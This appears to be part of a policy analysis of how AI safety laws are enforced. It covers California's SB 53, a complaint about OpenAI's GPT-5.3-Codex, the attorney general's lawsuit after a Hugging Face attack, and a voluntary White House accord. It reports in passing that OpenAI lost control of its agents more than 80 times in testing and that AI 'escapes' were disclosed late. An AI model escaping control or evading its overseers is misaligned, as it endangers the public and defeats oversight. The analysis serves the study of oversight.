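California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly holds developers to safety practices they design themselves. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new advanced model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers.

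*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be useless, but waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and gives public bodies evidence with which to check them. California still has to settle how much detail a framework needs and how to sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters a lot for enforcement, because an agency can hardly prove that a firm broke a vague promise.

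Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The invented firm with annual sales of $40 billion takes in that much in about 13 minutes. In the running case, where skipping the tests gains the firm $20 million, even certain punishment would not deter it unless the attorney general could prove at least 20 separate violations. The penalty is better suited to deterring late reports, which save a firm some staff time. Europe's maximum fine is large enough to deter many breaches if firms expect the Commission to use it.

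### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about six weeks when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released without certain safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said its framework didn't require them because the model lacked long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for a long time. It based that assessment on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. The company has also said it has no definitive way to measure that ability.

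Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disputed OpenAI's reading and accused the company of refusing to admit that it hadn't followed its plan. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any finding on the complaint.

This silence doesn't prove that he would ignore a clear violation, because no authority has established that there was one. He may also have looked into it privately. Still, the case shows how hard enforcement can be when a firm writes the rule, decides when it applies and runs the tests that settle the matter. The evidence was mostly inside OpenAI, the complaint identified no victim, and the maximum penalty for one violation was $1 million. These facts suggest that k was high and b was low.

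### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Attorney General Rob Bonta acted much more forcefully after the July attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates his formal investigation and first subpoena to September. He filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about how secure its tests were. It says the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of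 a few dozen messages.

The front page of the complaint lists California's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also lists only these two claims. A breach of SB 53 could still support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law covers "unlawful" business practices, but Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53.

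The remedies may explain his choice. Bonta wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to only $400,000. They would be serious if the court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, but the order and the loss of profits, neither of which SB 53 provides for, are probably the greater threat. Bonta also doesn't have to prove what OpenAI's framework meant.

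OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company also pointed out that it had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

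OpenAI's complaint has some support, since Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in her speech to the EU's experts. But much of California's case concerns what OpenAI told the public and how it responded to subpoenas, and other firms may have behaved differently. An office with enough lawyers for only one such case also has to choose which developer to pursue first. Bonta could answer the charge of favouritism by publishing the criteria he will use to choose the next case. Other developers would then also know how to avoid a case against them. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

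### Whether enforcers need a visible incident

Enforcers outside California also responded to the attack. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

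The model would predict this. A public attack raises b, because voters notice who responds to it. It lowers k, because the victim and the company publish evidence that an inspector would otherwise have to find. L probably falls too, because a politician can more easily defend a case against a powerful company when other states led by both parties are asking the same questions.

Two cases can't isolate the effect of visibility, though. The attack had an identified victim and the alleged Codex breach did not, and the facts of the attack were much clearer. Bonta's office had also had more time to prepare by the summer. In November 2025 he was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this kind of work, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

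If enforcers wait for incidents, deterrence becomes much weaker. Suppose that skipping a safeguard leads to a public incident one time in 50, and that the attorney general then always sues and wins. A firm that gains 20 by skipping the safeguard would need to face a loss of 1,000 to be deterred. If the state instead punished 40 per cent of skipped safeguards, whether or not anything went wrong, a loss of 50 would be enough.

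Waiting for incidents also rewards firms that hide them. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The figure of 80 losses of control came from OpenAI itself, and Bonta used it when he announced the lawsuit. Other developers may conclude that counting less carefully or saying less is safer. To avoid this, the state would have to punish silence more heavily than disclosure. Bonta has made a start by suing partly over OpenAI's failure to answer questions.

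His office is also asking anyone with relevant information to come forward. That is an easy way to raise p, but it suggests the office still depends on outsiders and the company for its evidence.

### Whether a state sues an industry that pays its bills

California has a strong financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. This helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, so L was not high enough to stop the state in this case.

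Part of the explanation is probably that Attorney General Rob Bonta gets most of the credit for the lawsuit, while the governor has to worry more about the budget. Bonta is elected separately, and the governor can't dismiss him. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta promoted the lawsuit to voters in his weekly newsletter. He also had a reputation to protect. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that he approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under an agreement that included security commitments. An attack less than a year later reflected badly on that agreement.

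Elections do not reliably lead to enforcement. An elected attorney general has a large b in a famous case but a small one when the violation is a missing report that voters have never heard of. Elections also leave firms guessing what the next attorney general will want.

The remedies put little of California's income at risk either. A court could order OpenAI to test its models more securely while the company kept selling them and attracting investors. Asking the court to halt a profitable product or stop the company from training its next model would better test the state's independence. Until Bonta asks for something like that, the lawsuit shows that California will accuse a company it depends on, but not that it will impose a sanction that would really hurt the company.

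SB 53 depends on a small group of experts, and the state and the developers both recruit from it. Two people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't suggest that anyone softened their advice.

### Judgments on the two enforcers

| Check | European Commission | California's attorney general |
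|---|---|---|
| Benefit of acting (b) | High for a first case | High after a public attack, low for a breach on paper |
| Cost of the case (k) | High while courts have not settled how the Act treats testing | High, because OpenAI controls most of the evidence |
| Political and economic cost (L) | High, mainly because of the United States | Moderate, and higher if a remedy threatened revenue |
| Inspection | Strong access to models, but no set frequency | Dependent on disclosures, subpoenas and tips |
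| Independence | Enforces the Act and also conducts trade policy | Protected from the governor, exposed to voters |
| Usable penalties | Moderate fines and binding commitments; withdrawal only in an emergency | Court orders and loss of profits; SB 53's fines are too small for major breaches |
| Commitment | Weak, with no duty to open a case | Weak, with no duty to sue |

All the entries are judgments, and the Commission's L is probably the least certain. If the Commission opens both cases in December or January despite American objections, outsiders should lower their estimate of L. California's entries are based mainly on one unfinished lawsuit.

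Commitment would be the best place for either authority to start if it made only one reform. The Commission could set itself a deadline of, say, six months after a serious incident to open proceedings or publish its reasons for not doing so. California could require the attorney general to publish a response to every well-documented complaint under SB 53. These changes would make it harder for either authority to ignore a breach without anyone noticing, though neither would force a sanction.

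### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen an arrangement without penalties. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

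For a firm that signed, F is therefore only the embarrassment of breaking a promise, plus any informal pressure from the White House. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but an overseer who cannot impose sanctions has no penalty to threaten firms with. The outside auditors could still be useful if they published their findings, though their value would depend on who chose and paid them, as it does under the state audit laws.

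California's lawsuit suggests that the accord could matter more than its text implies. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. A company that advertised its signature and then ignored the accord might face a similar accusation under state consumer law, and a state attorney general could then enforce a promise that the White House could not. A binding federal duty would be more direct, and Reuters reports that some legislators have proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.
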